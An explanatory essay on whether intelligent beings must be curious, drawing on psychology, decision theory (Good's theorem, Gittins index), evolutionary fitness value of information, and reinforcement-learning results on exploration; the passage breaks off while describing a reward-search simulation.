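# Curiosity and information-seeking in evolved minds and learning machines

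## What it means to say that every intelligent being will be curious

Curiosity is the desire to find things out. Psychologists study it in adults and children, biologists look for it in how animals play and approach unfamiliar objects, and computer scientists have tried to build something like it into machines. Some writers treat it as a feature of intelligence in general. On their view, a clever creature on another planet or a sufficiently capable machine would also try to learn about its world.

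Whether that is true depends a good deal on what it means. Information-seeking is acting in order to learn something, whatever the reason for wanting to know. Curiosity is narrower: a motive to gain information that does not depend on a known use for it. Someone who checks a timetable before leaving for the station is seeking information. Someone who pores over the timetables of a country she will never visit is curious. With that distinction in hand, the prediction splits into three claims of increasing strength:

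- Weak claim: every successful mind seeks information that it can soon use.
- Middle claim: every successful mind also gathers information that has no known use yet.
- Strong claim: every successful mind values information as an end and will give up other rewards for it.

A mind could satisfy the weak claim without ever asking an idle question, so the claim is not really about curiosity. It is also the claim that the most people could accept, and it is easy to argue for it and then state the strong claim as the conclusion.

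### Who makes the prediction

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) made an early attempt to say what any intelligent alien must be like. He argued that all problem-solvers face limits on space, time and materials, and that evolution tries simple ideas before complicated ones, so alien minds should arrive at many of the same simple ideas as human minds, including arithmetic. He listed seven ingredients that intelligent aliens should share: subgoals, descriptions built from parts, symbols for causes, memories, the economical use of resources, planning and self-awareness. The list does not include curiosity. The closest Minsky came was to remark that a mind that notices any change has to look for something responsible. He thought this habit was evolution's best way of making us search for the regularities that allow prediction and control. On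 this account, the search for causes serves a practical purpose, so it differs from wanting knowledge for its own sake. Minsky also called his arguments "very weak" and suggested that they might hold only for minds still occupied with survival, communication and control of their surroundings.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021) quotes a passage from the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum's book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* in which "Curiosity will drive philosophy" on other worlds, social interaction will drive art, and such traits arise "almost inevitably" from the skills of an intelligent species. The prediction rests on convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at similar solutions to similar problems, as birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects all evolved wings. When questioned further, Kershenbaum said that many planets may have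 only simple life, but that beings that can build a radio telescope must have passed through stages in which "it was advantageous to be curious". That is plausible, but considering only species that build telescopes already selects for those that investigate things, so we learn little about clever species that never built any.

On Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, the particle physicist Daniel Whiteson observed that people who imagine discussing physics with aliens assume that the aliens are trying to figure out the universe, and said, "Maybe that's just a human thing." People made cheese and forged swords for a long time without understanding why their methods worked, so Whiteson can imagine civilisations with advanced technology and no science. This example counts against the claim that every intelligent being wants explanations, but not against the claim that every intelligent being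 seeks information, because the cheesemakers still had to find out which batches were fit to eat.

Writers on artificial intelligence make a separate argument that starts from goals instead of evolution. Knowledge helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent should want some. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The abstract lists drives to model and improve oneself, to clarify and protect one's goals, to avoid harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. It does not name curiosity, although a system that models its own operation is pursuing one sort of knowledge, and the reasoning about resources extends easily to information.

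The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more explicit and more guarded claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gaining information is one such goal, since "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". But Bostrom sees no general reason to expect an agent to pursue knowledge that does nothing for its goals. An agent with reliable expert advice may need to know little itself. Where learning takes time, effort or storage, an agent may do better with less of it, and some goals even require ignorance of certain facts. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

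Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. He lists scientific curiosity among the values that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence will have. Its only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi.

Bostrom accepts something close to the weak claim and rejects the strong one. Kershenbaum's remarks fit the middle claim reasonably well, and they don't imply that a creature must sacrifice food or safety for knowledge. The two also differ in which minds they mean by "every". Bostrom means all possible minds, so one coherent description of an incurious genius is enough to refute the strong claim. Kershenbaum means minds that evolution produces. Bostrom allows that an evolved alien may well have the motives typical of evolved creatures, while an artificial mind need share none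 of them. Only evidence about natural selection and current methods of training machines, not the pi calculator example, can settle whether either process would ever produce an incurious mind that does well.

### What psychologists mean by curiosity

Psychologists have written about curiosity since the early days of their field. In 1899 William James called it "the impulse towards better cognition" (quoted in Kidd and Hayden, 2015, *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*). But Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that theorists and experimenters had mostly ignored exploratory behaviour until about fifteen years earlier, and that the first demonstrations of its power in higher animals upset the prevailing theories of motivation.

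Daniel Berlyne's classification of curiosity is still in use, and Kidd and Hayden describe its two dimensions. The first separates perceptual curiosity, which drives an organism towards new sights, sounds and objects and fades as they become familiar, from epistemic curiosity, which aims at knowledge and which Berlyne thought largely human. The second separates specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, a general desire for stimulation of the kind boredom produces. Monkeys show specific curiosity when they work at mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and rats show diversive curiosity when they prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze despite having no task to perform there.

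The line between perceptual and epistemic curiosity is not firm. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues point out in *Curiosity-driven exploration* that perceptual curiosity can leave long-lasting memories that might well count as knowledge, and that other animals acquire knowledge too. This matters for the claim that every intelligent being will be curious, because if epistemic curiosity is defined as unique to humans, no experiment could find it in a crow.

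In *The psychology of curiosity*, George Loewenstein (1994) proposed that curiosity is a form of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. On this account, curiosity is rather like hunger, in that a little information sharpens it and enough information satisfies it, at least for a while. Kidd and Hayden cite a supporting experiment with trivia questions. Participants were least curious when they had no idea of the answer or felt certain of it, and most curious when they had some idea but lacked confidence. When they were most curious, they would pay to learn an answer they could have had for free after the session.

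The idea of an information gap fits human trivia players well, but it is harder to apply to simple animals, because perceiving a gap seems to require some awareness of one's own ignorance. Researchers define curiosity as "the intrinsic desire to know" and report it in primates, birds, rats, octopuses and, some say, fruit flies. *Lecture 2*, an Oxford philosophy handout, asks whether there is any reason to think that all these animals could have such a desire.

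Kidd and Hayden propose studying curiosity before settling on a definition. They treat it loosely as "a drive state for information" and ask the four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen posed about any behaviour: what it is good for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it, and how it develops over a lifetime. They start with a loose definition because a stricter one is hard to apply. Many researchers reserve "curiosity" for information-seeking that comes from an inner motive, but an observer often cannot tell an inner motive from an outer one, and animals and babies cannot explain their motives.

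This is sensible advice for running experiments, but it causes a problem when judging a universal claim. If curiosity includes every drive for information, "all minds are curious" follows directly from the weak claim. Under the narrower definition, which requires a motive that does not depend on a known use for the information, the weak claim does not settle whether all minds are curious.

### The vocabulary of learning machines

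To ask the same question of a machine one needs a few terms from computer science. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them: a monkey, a chess program, a robot. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting, higher when things go well by the designer's standard. Reinforcement learning is the method of adjusting a policy, by trial and error, so that it collects more reward over time. The usual target is a discounted sum,

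r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 in third place counts as 8.1. Since learning something now usually pays off later, an agent with a low γ has less reason to bother.

Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen if they take a given action and lets them compare plans without trying each one. Every such learner has to divide its time between exploration, trying options whose results are uncertain, and exploitation, taking the option that looks best so far. A designer may let exploration emerge from the ordinary reward or may encourage it directly with an intrinsic reward, which the program computes from what the agent experiences or learns rather than from its success at the task.

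Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start with a different kind of training, called pretraining. The model reads a vast body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half adds 1 bit to the penalty, and a probability of one eighth adds 3 bits. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. A model can learn an enormous amount this way, but it does not choose what to read, so there is no act of seeking to observe.

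A model can choose what information to seek once developers let it act, for instance by searching the web, running code or asking the user a question. Developers can then train it with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result of a task, such as whether a program passes its tests. This training still strengthens the habit of looking things up if doing so tends to produce right answers. It is unclear whether the model would keep looking things up when no answer depended on it.

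### One act, three explanations

Kidd and Hayden discuss a rhesus monkey that performs a colour-discrimination task for the chance to look around at its surroundings. The same behaviour could fit the weak, middle or strong claim. The monkey may expect to see something it can act on, such as food or a threat, which is the kind of information-seeking in the weak claim. It may have a general policy of looking whenever it can, because doing so benefited its ancestors often enough, whether or not this particular view is useful. That fits the middle claim. Or the view may itself be a reward, as a grape would be, which is what the strong claim requires.

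The last two readings can both be true. An animal might value information for its own sake because animals that did so left more offspring. Evidence that curiosity was useful to a species therefore does not show that its members seek knowledge only because it is useful.

Suppose that engineers train a delivery robot by reinforcement learning, and it leaves its usual route to enter a corridor it has never been in. Its world model may predict a fair chance that the corridor is a short cut on this trip. Alternatively, the engineers may have trained it in thousands of buildings where early detours helped with later errands, so that its policy now favours detours even when no current errand calls for one. Or they may have added an intrinsic reward for unfamiliar scenes, which the robot will go on collecting even when the detour makes a parcel late. Film of the robot would look the same in each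 case. Unlike the zoologist, the engineers can read the reward function and train a second robot without the bonus. But the code shows only what was rewarded in training. To learn what the finished policy will give up for a new corridor, they have to vary what the robot loses by entering one and observe whether it still goes in.

### What would count against each claim

All three claims are about every intelligent being, so a single clear exception to any of them would disprove it, and examples of curious species can't prove it, however many we find. What counts as a clear exception is different for each claim.

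A counterexample to the weak claim would be a mind that does well while regularly passing up information that is easy to get and likely to improve its next choices. The adult sea squirt does not qualify, because it has hardly any choices left to improve. Nor does an agent that relies on a trustworthy adviser for facts. Exceptions may be hard to find because a very simple mechanism is enough for information-seeking. Kidd and Hayden describe how the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, searches a new patch locally for about fifteen minutes and then abruptly makes long, directed movements elsewhere. This pattern balances expected food against information about food, and a network of three neurons could plausibly produce it. The weak claim would be impossible to refute if failing to seek useful information were itself counted as a lack of success. Success therefore needs a separate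 measure, such as survival and offspring for an animal, or the score on a task for a machine.

The middle claim would be false if a successful mind stopped investigating as soon as it saw no use in it, even when investigating was safe and took no time or energy from anything else. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that animals' avoidance of new things is well documented, and that preference for novelty varies considerably between individuals and between experimental set-ups. Avoidance alone does not refute the claim, because an animal that avoids a strange object may be both frightened of it and curious about it. In one line of work that they review, researchers interpret the avoidance as the individual animal's estimate of threat. A fair test has to remove the danger first and make sure that the animal has not found a use that the experimenter overlooked.

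The decisive evidence on the strong claim concerns whether minds will give up reward for information. Modirshanechi and colleagues separate experiments in which seeking information has no effect on the subject's reward from those in which it lowers or raises the reward. In the first kind, humans and other animals consistently choose to find out about unknown stimuli or about rewards that are coming anyway. This is evidence that they prefer to have information, but the preference might be very weak. A successful mind that sought information when its reward was unaffected, but stopped when it would lose even a little reward, would contradict the strong claim but not the middle one.

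*The demand for and avoidance of information* cites several experiments in which people made real sacrifices to satisfy curiosity about things of no practical use to them. It also describes people who avoid information on questions they dislike thinking about. Such avoidance does not refute the strong claim, since a person can value knowledge but dread a particular answer more. An experiment in which a subject declines to learn one unwelcome fact therefore does not show that the subject lacks curiosity.

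## How to work out when information is worth its cost

The weak claim, that every successful mind seeks information it can soon use, may sound too obvious to need an argument. But finding things out takes time and can be dangerous, so a creature that looked into everything relevant to its next choice could easily do worse than one that looked into very little. Decision theorists have a standard way of working out which questions are worth the trouble. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses:

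value of information = expected reward from learning first and then choosing − expected reward from choosing now.

Suppose an animal can feed at either of two patches. The known patch yields 0.5 units of food per visit. The unknown patch has a 0.4 probability of yielding 1 unit on every visit and a 0.6 probability of yielding nothing on every visit. For a single visit, the known patch is better, because the unknown one yields only 0.4 on average. Now suppose the animal can first climb a hill, without giving up any food, and see whether the unknown patch has food. Four times in ten it will see food there and collect 1. The other six times it will go to the known patch and collect 0.5. Its average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 without the view, so the view is worth 0.2 and the animal should give up no more than that to get it.

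If the known patch yielded 1 per visit, the same view would be worth nothing, because the animal would feed there whatever it saw. An answer that cannot change the choice has no value in this sense, however interesting it is.

### Why free information never lowers an ideal chooser's prospects

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal chooser can always expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before choosing. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why anyone would rather bet on fuller evidence if a probability is just a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view, the odds on a horse given only the name of its jockey are as correct as the odds given everything known about the race. Good answered that fuller evidence leads to better bets. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that others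 had made similar arguments earlier. Frank Ramsey left an unpublished note with a similar proof, Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

The agent in the proof must choose one act from a list. It does not know which of several hypotheses H₁, H₂, … is true, but it gives each a probability P(Hᵢ). The utility uᵢⱼ is how good the outcome of act j would be, by the agent's own standard, if Hᵢ is true. A free observation will have exactly one of the results E₁, E₂, ….

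1. An agent that chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility, and so expects maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
2. An agent that looks first and sees Eₖ revises its probabilities to P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) and takes the act that is best by the new ones. It then expects maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.
3. Before looking, it does not know which result it will get, so it weights each by P(Eₖ). Since P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), the expected utility of looking first is Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
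4. Under any hypothesis, the probabilities of the results add up to 1. The figure in step 1 is therefore the same as maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
5. The expressions in steps 3 and 4 differ only in whether the agent picks the best act separately for each result or picks one act to use whatever the result. Picking separately can never give a lower total. It gives the same total only if some single act is best, or ties for best, after every result.

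The theorem concerns expectations, so a true but misleading clue can still send an ideal chooser to the wrong patch on a given day. The proof also assumes that the observation costs nothing, that the agent revises its beliefs by the rules of probability and then acts on them, and that looking does not change which hypothesis is true or how good any act would be.

The last assumption fails more often than one might think. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a reader who must choose between a crime novel and a biography and prefers the novel for its suspense. A plot summary is free, but she is right not to read it, because it would spoil the novel and leave her with the biography.

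### When the animal has to pay with a meal

Most animals have no such hill and can find out about a patch only by going there. The first visit to the unknown patch yields 0.4 on average instead of 0.5, so the animal gives up 0.1 to get the information. It then gains 0.2 on each later visit because it can feed at the better patch. Over N visits, staying at the known patch earns 0.5N, while trying the unknown patch once and then keeping the better one earns 0.4 + 0.7(N − 1).

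An animal with one visit left should therefore not explore. With two visits left, exploring is slightly better than not exploring, and with ten it is clearly better.

Danger changes the sums. Let the first try kill the animal with probability d, and let death forfeit everything, including the food from that visit. Exploring then pays only if

(1 − d) × (0.4 + 0.7(N − 1)) > 0.5N.

| Visits left | Stay | Try once, keep the better | Highest risk of death worth taking |
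|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | none |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | about 9% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | about 25% |
| 100 | 50.0 | 69.7 | about 28% |

The acceptable risk rises with the number of visits but levels off below 2/7, or about 29%, because a longer life gives the animal more time to use what it learns but also more to lose. Many animals avoid new things, and this may simply be the right response to that tradeoff.

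### The Gittins index

The two-patch problem is easy because one visit shows which patch is better and there are only two sensible plans. With a dozen patches that each reveal their quality gradually, there are enormously many plans. Mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In his lecture slides *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Richard Weber repeats a story about a well-known scholar who, when told that someone had solved the problem, replied that by its nature it could not be solved.

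John Gittins had in fact solved it in the 1970s, for rewards that the agent discounts by a factor γ at each step. The method is to take one uncertain option at a time and set it against an imaginary alternative that pays a fixed amount every turn. The fixed amount at which the agent would be indifferent between them is the option's Gittins index. Gittins proved that an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always taking the option with the highest index. In symbols, the index is the largest value, over all rules for when to stop, of

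(expected discounted reward before stopping) ÷ (expected discounted time before stopping).

For the unknown patch, the best rule is to leave after one visit if it is empty and otherwise to stay for good. The expected discounted reward is then 0.4/(1 − γ) and the expected discounted time is 0.6 + 0.4/(1 − γ). Dividing reward by time gives an index of 0.4/(1 − 0.6γ). When γ is 0.9, the index is about 0.87, so an untried patch that yields 0.4 on average is worth as much as one that is certain to yield 0.87, because the animal can leave if the patch is bad and stay if it is good. When γ is 0, only the next meal counts and the index is 0.4. The index exceeds the known patch's 0.5 when γ is above one third.

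Weber applies the index to drug trials. One drug has had two successes and three failures, and another has had six successes and seven failures. If every success rate was equally likely before the trials, the estimated rates are 0.43 and 0.47. But with γ at 0.9, the first drug has a slightly higher index because it has been tried less and there is more to learn about it, so the doctor should give it to the next patient.

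The index can also correct a short-sighted estimate of a look's value. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe a chooser who may keep only one prize and already has an open box containing 10. Each of two closed boxes costs 1 to open. Box A contains 14 half the time and box B contains 18 one time in five, and both are otherwise empty. If the chooser could open only one more box, A would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But the best plan is to open B first and then open A only if B is empty, which is worth 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with A. The indices are 12 for A and 13 for B, so they correctly rank B first.

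The theorem holds only if the agent knows the odds, the options are independent, and each option stays the same while the agent is elsewhere. A patch that regrows or that competitors are eating does not meet the last condition. Scully and Terenin show that the index often performs well when these conditions are not met, though it is then not guaranteed to be optimal.

Weber also points out that an agent that gives up an uncertain option for a known reward learns nothing more about that option, so it never has a reason to return. Even an agent that explores optimally can therefore permanently abandon the better option after an unlucky start.

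### Measuring information in offspring

Natural selection depends on how many descendants survive, which is not quite the same as average reward. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) considers organisms such as desert annuals, whose seeds have one chance to reproduce once they germinate. A good or bad year affects the whole population at once, and a lineage's numbers multiply from year to year, so a single year with no survivors ends the lineage. Over many generations, the winning strategy is the one with the highest average logarithm of fitness, which is the lineage's long-run growth rate. The fitness value of a cue, such as early rain, is how much this rate rises when the organism responds to the cue as well as it can.

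We can also measure what a cue provides without considering survival. The entropy of the environment, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how uncertain its state is. The mutual information between cue and environment is the average amount by which seeing the cue reduces that entropy.

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues show that the two measures are closely connected. For example, a plant might face ten equally likely kinds of year and survive only if its form matches the year. Without a cue, a lineage does best by spreading its seeds evenly over all ten forms, and a tenth survive. A cue that narrows the possibilities to five carries 1 bit and lets the lineage spread its seeds over only five forms, which doubles the share that survive to a fifth.

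The match is exact only if the organism's best strategy, with and without the cue, is to spread its bets in proportion to the odds, or is equivalent to doing so. In general, the mutual information is an upper limit on the cue's value. In another of their examples, one form has a fitness of 5 in wet years and 1 in dry years, and the other has 1 in wet years and 3 in dry. When wet and dry years are equally likely, a perfect forecast carries 1 bit of information but is worth about 0.65 bits by their formula, enough to multiply growth by about 1.56 each generation. When nine years in ten are wet, the forecast is worth 0.16 bits, because a plant that always prepares for rain is usually right.

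The limit applies to information about conditions that affect the organism. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that the time of sunrise on Mars contains as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, but hardly any species can use it. The limit also holds only when every individual sees the same cue. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) shows that when each individual senses its own signal, the average benefit is greater than the mutual information, because selection favours those that happen to get better signals.

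*Information and fitness in two-state systems* models a population in a fluctuating environment and finds that fitness keeps rising with information, but each further gain in information adds less than the one before. If each gain takes the same effort, the organism should eventually stop gathering information.

### Seeking information without a brain

None of these calculations requires the seeker to feel any interest in the answer. *'Infotaxis' as a strategy for searching without gradients* (Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman, 2007) demonstrates this well. A bacterium can find food by moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical. A moth usually cannot find a mate this way, because moving air breaks the scent into scattered patches with long gaps between them. Vergassola and colleagues designed a search rule, infotaxis, for these conditions.

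The searcher keeps a map that gives each location a probability of containing the source. Every whiff of scent changes the map, and so does every moment without one. Before each step, the searcher considers moving to a neighbouring square or standing still, and picks whichever it expects to reduce the entropy S of the map most. For square j the expected change is

P(j) × (−S) + (1 − P(j)) × (average change in entropy from the whiffs it might get there).

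The term before the plus sign covers the chance that the source is at j, which would remove all uncertainty, so it draws the searcher towards the most likely squares. The term after it covers what the searcher would learn at j if the source were somewhere else. Exploitation and exploration both come from the single goal of reducing uncertainty, and the formula has no term for food or mates.

In simulations without wind, the average search time grew in proportion to the starting distance when that distance was large. Waiting at each point long enough to average out the noise would have made the search time grow exponentially with distance. With wind, the simulated paths zigzagged and swept from side to side, much like the paths of flying moths.

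A computer program can follow this rule, so information-seeking does not need a brain. It is less clear whether any brainless organism follows it. Vergassola and colleagues found it hard to imagine a single cell performing the calculation, and suggested looking for simpler approximations. They also warned that although moths and the program take similar paths, they may not decide in the same way.

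Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, tested infotaxis in spaces of one to four dimensions and found that it reaches the source reliably and efficiently, but not quite as fast as possible. They found several ways to beat it, including a program that learned a nearly optimal strategy by deep reinforcement learning with no prior human knowledge. The margin seemed to shrink as the number of dimensions rose. A searcher that aims for information is therefore slower than one that aims directly at reaching the source, though the difference may be small.

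### When it is better not to know

An animal with little time left has few chances to use what it learns, and an animal that samples something deadly may have none. But information can also be worthless to an animal that is safe and has a long life ahead of it.

Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, restate Good's result in terms of reproductive value and look for cases in which the value of information is exactly zero. One is a constant world, where the animal could observe only one thing. Another is an emergency in which only one action leads to survival, so there is nothing to decide. They add mixed cases, in which the cue an animal could respond to never comes, or a cue comes but the animal has no adequate response. If looking has a cost c, its net value in all these cases is −c, so the animal does better not to look.

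Field and Bonsall suggest that this could help explain sleep. It is easy to see why an animal would lie still when it has nothing useful to do, but harder to see why it would also stop monitoring its surroundings. They argue that if an animal is safe for a while and will stay inactive anyway, monitoring uses energy and changes nothing. Animals could therefore have stopped monitoring even without the vital function that biologists usually assume requires it. Their model shows that sleep could have begun this way, but they offer no evidence that it did, and they do not deny that sleep now has vital functions.

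Other agents can make knowledge harmful even when it is free. Suppose two farmers know that one of their two crops will fail, and that each crop is equally likely to be the one. If they agree in advance to share the surviving harvest of 10 equally, each is sure to get 5. But suppose one farmer finds out whose crop will fail before they agree, and the other knows she has found out. She would offer to share only if her own crop were going to fail, so the other refuses, and each is left with either 10 or nothing. If each farmer's utility is the square root of the harvest they receive, the informed farmer's expected utility falls from 2.24 to 1.58. She would have gained if she had found out in secret, because her neighbour could not have responded to what she knew.

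In a stranger case from Schwarz, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, or $2 in a white box if she expected you not to. You think the two are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth 50 cents by your original estimate. On causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects, you should not look.

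Ignorance of this kind might also evolve. *The evolution of strategic ignorance in strategic interaction* (Schmid and Hilbe, 2021) uses two simple models to show how organisms or people could come to forgo free information that would help them decide. *Ignorance is sometimes bliss*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports a possible example in bees. Workers cannot tell which bees carry more of their genes, though they would help those bees more if relatedness were all that mattered. Two biologists at the university argue that this ignorance preserves harmony in the colony.

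### Exploring without end in a world with traps

In the two-patch example the animal takes the risk once. If it accepted a 9% chance of death at each of ten new patches, it would have about a 39% chance of surviving them all. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove what happens to an agent that never stops exploring.

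One standard that theorists have used for learning agents is strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best attainable from its current position. This is a modest demand because an agent at the bottom of a pit only has to do as well as any agent could down there. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of pits by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake.

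Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and instead assume that, in the real environment, no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. They call this assumption No Heaven. They then prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to the agent or eventually becomes impossible for it to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great many ordinary abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

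For the proof, suppose that the agent has tried some sequence of actions a hundred times and then stops for good. There is a possible environment that matches everything it has seen but in which the next attempt would bring maximal reward for ever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, and it cannot tell from experience whether it is in that environment or the real one, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent keeps trying everything for as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If one of the things it tries has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. A weaker standard, which requires good performance only on average over time, leads to nearly the same conclusion.

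One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never find out, but he did not try it.

An agent that maximises expected reward by its own beliefs may also leave a question unanswered. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of ½, while another gives nothing but might, from some unknown date, begin to give 1. The agent starts out thinking it equally likely that this change will happen at some point and that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early test raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if a test at step 100 fails, any further test has an expected score of at most about 0.455, against 0.5 for the safe action. The agent may be missing a higher reward, but on its evidence it is right to stop testing. The reward lost by testing is enough to end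 exploration here, even though the example contains no trap.

The theorem applies to agents that must eventually do well in every computable world, so it does not show that curiosity is fatal in general. No animal needs to do nearly that much, and a creature with a limited appetite for novelty is outside the theorem's scope. A cautious agent can also still learn. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and they prove that it comes to perform at least as well as the mentor while handing over control less and less.

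### What follows for the three claims

The weak claim follows for a mind when all of these conditions hold:

- It cannot already predict what it would observe, and different observations would call for different actions.
- It is able to take those actions, and it draws sensible conclusions from what it sees.
- It has enough choices ahead of it to recover the cost of looking.
- That cost, including any risk of death or other permanent loss, is less than the expected gain.
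- Looking does not make things worse in some other way, for example by spoiling the thing it wants or by changing how others treat it.

A mind in this position expects to do better by seeking information than by choosing at once. But every successful mind in this position will do so only if the benefit is large enough, and the competition strong enough, for minds that neglect useful information to fall behind. An animal with plenty of food and no rivals could ignore many small improvements and still thrive.

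The middle claim does not follow, because the value of information comes entirely from the choices it might improve, though its use can be uncertain. Suppose an animal loses 0.1 units of value by finding the way to a distant waterhole, and knowing the way would gain it 2 units in a drought. The trip is worthwhile if the chance of drought is above 5%. But an animal that knows about droughts already has a use in mind. If it can think of no use, it cannot estimate the information's value unless it has some reason to expect that odd facts in general will turn out to be useful. That may be true in our world, and training on many different tasks might build the expectation into a machine, but it is not part of Good's theorem.

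The example gives even less support to the strong claim that an animal values knowledge above food. The animal that gives up 0.1 units of food to try the unknown patch expects to gain more than that on later visits. On its last visit, it has no later chance to use what it learns, so an ideal chooser goes to the known patch. An animal that valued the answer for its own sake might still try the unknown one.

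## Why natural selection might build a motive to know

An animal that finds something odd and sees no use for it can't calculate whether it is worth investigating. But its ancestors also found odd things, and those that investigated may have left more offspring. If investigating helped them reproduce on average, natural selection could favour animals that simply want to investigate, even though no single animal lives long enough to learn the average benefit.

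Suppose an animal comes across 100 unfamiliar objects in its life and gives up 0.1 units of food to inspect each one. It learns something useful from only five of them, and each of those discoveries brings in 4 units of food, usually much later. Inspecting everything uses 10 units and brings in 20, so the animal gains 10 units overall. If only two of the objects were useful, it would lose 2 units overall, and selection would favour indifference.

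A cleverer animal might work out in advance which five objects are worth inspecting. If it could do this without effort, it would gain 19.5 units. But thinking takes time and energy too, and if it uses more than 0.095 units per object, the animal that inspects everything does better.

Working out whether something is worth investigating would take a very large calculation. The animal would have to consider what might be true, what it might observe and what it could then do. Twenty yes-or-no facts about its surroundings make more than a million possible worlds, and ten steps with four possible moves at each make more than a million possible routes. An animal that just likes unfamiliar things can skip this calculation. The easier the calculation is, though, the less an animal gains from having the motive instead.

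Selection could also have produced a fixed reflex, such as sniffing every new object once. A reflex works well when the right response is the same everywhere, but an animal that wants something can learn how to get it where it lives, even though food and dangers may not be where its parents found them. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) similarly describes biological brains as having a small set of wants that keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Hunger is itself an indirect motive. An animal eats because it is hungry, without estimating how the meal will affect its reproductive success.

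### Searching for the best reward

Reinforcement learning theory explains how an agent learns from rewards, but Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that it leaves the source of the rewards unspecified. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested an evolutionary answer by simulation. Their method has two levels. An agent learns during its life from a reward function that it has from birth, and a search outside the agent looks for the reward function that leads to the most successful lives:

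1. Choose a reward function r.
2. Put a newborn agent with that reward function into an environment drawn at random from some family of environments, and let it learn for a lifetime. Call the record of its life h.
3. Score the life with a fitness function F, such as the number of meals eaten.
4. Repeat this in many environments and take the average.

The best reward function is then

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)],

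which means the r with the highest expected fitness. The candidates always include a reward for fitness itself, so the winner can never have lower expected fitness than that one. What the experiments can reveal is whether some other reward does better, and what it rewards.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Two boxes stood in two of the four corners and stayed there for the agent's whole life, but their positions varied between lives. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened one, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. The box then stayed open, with a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals.

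Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and whether the boxes were open, half-open or closed, but could not depend on the agent's location. The agent therefore had to learn where the boxes were.

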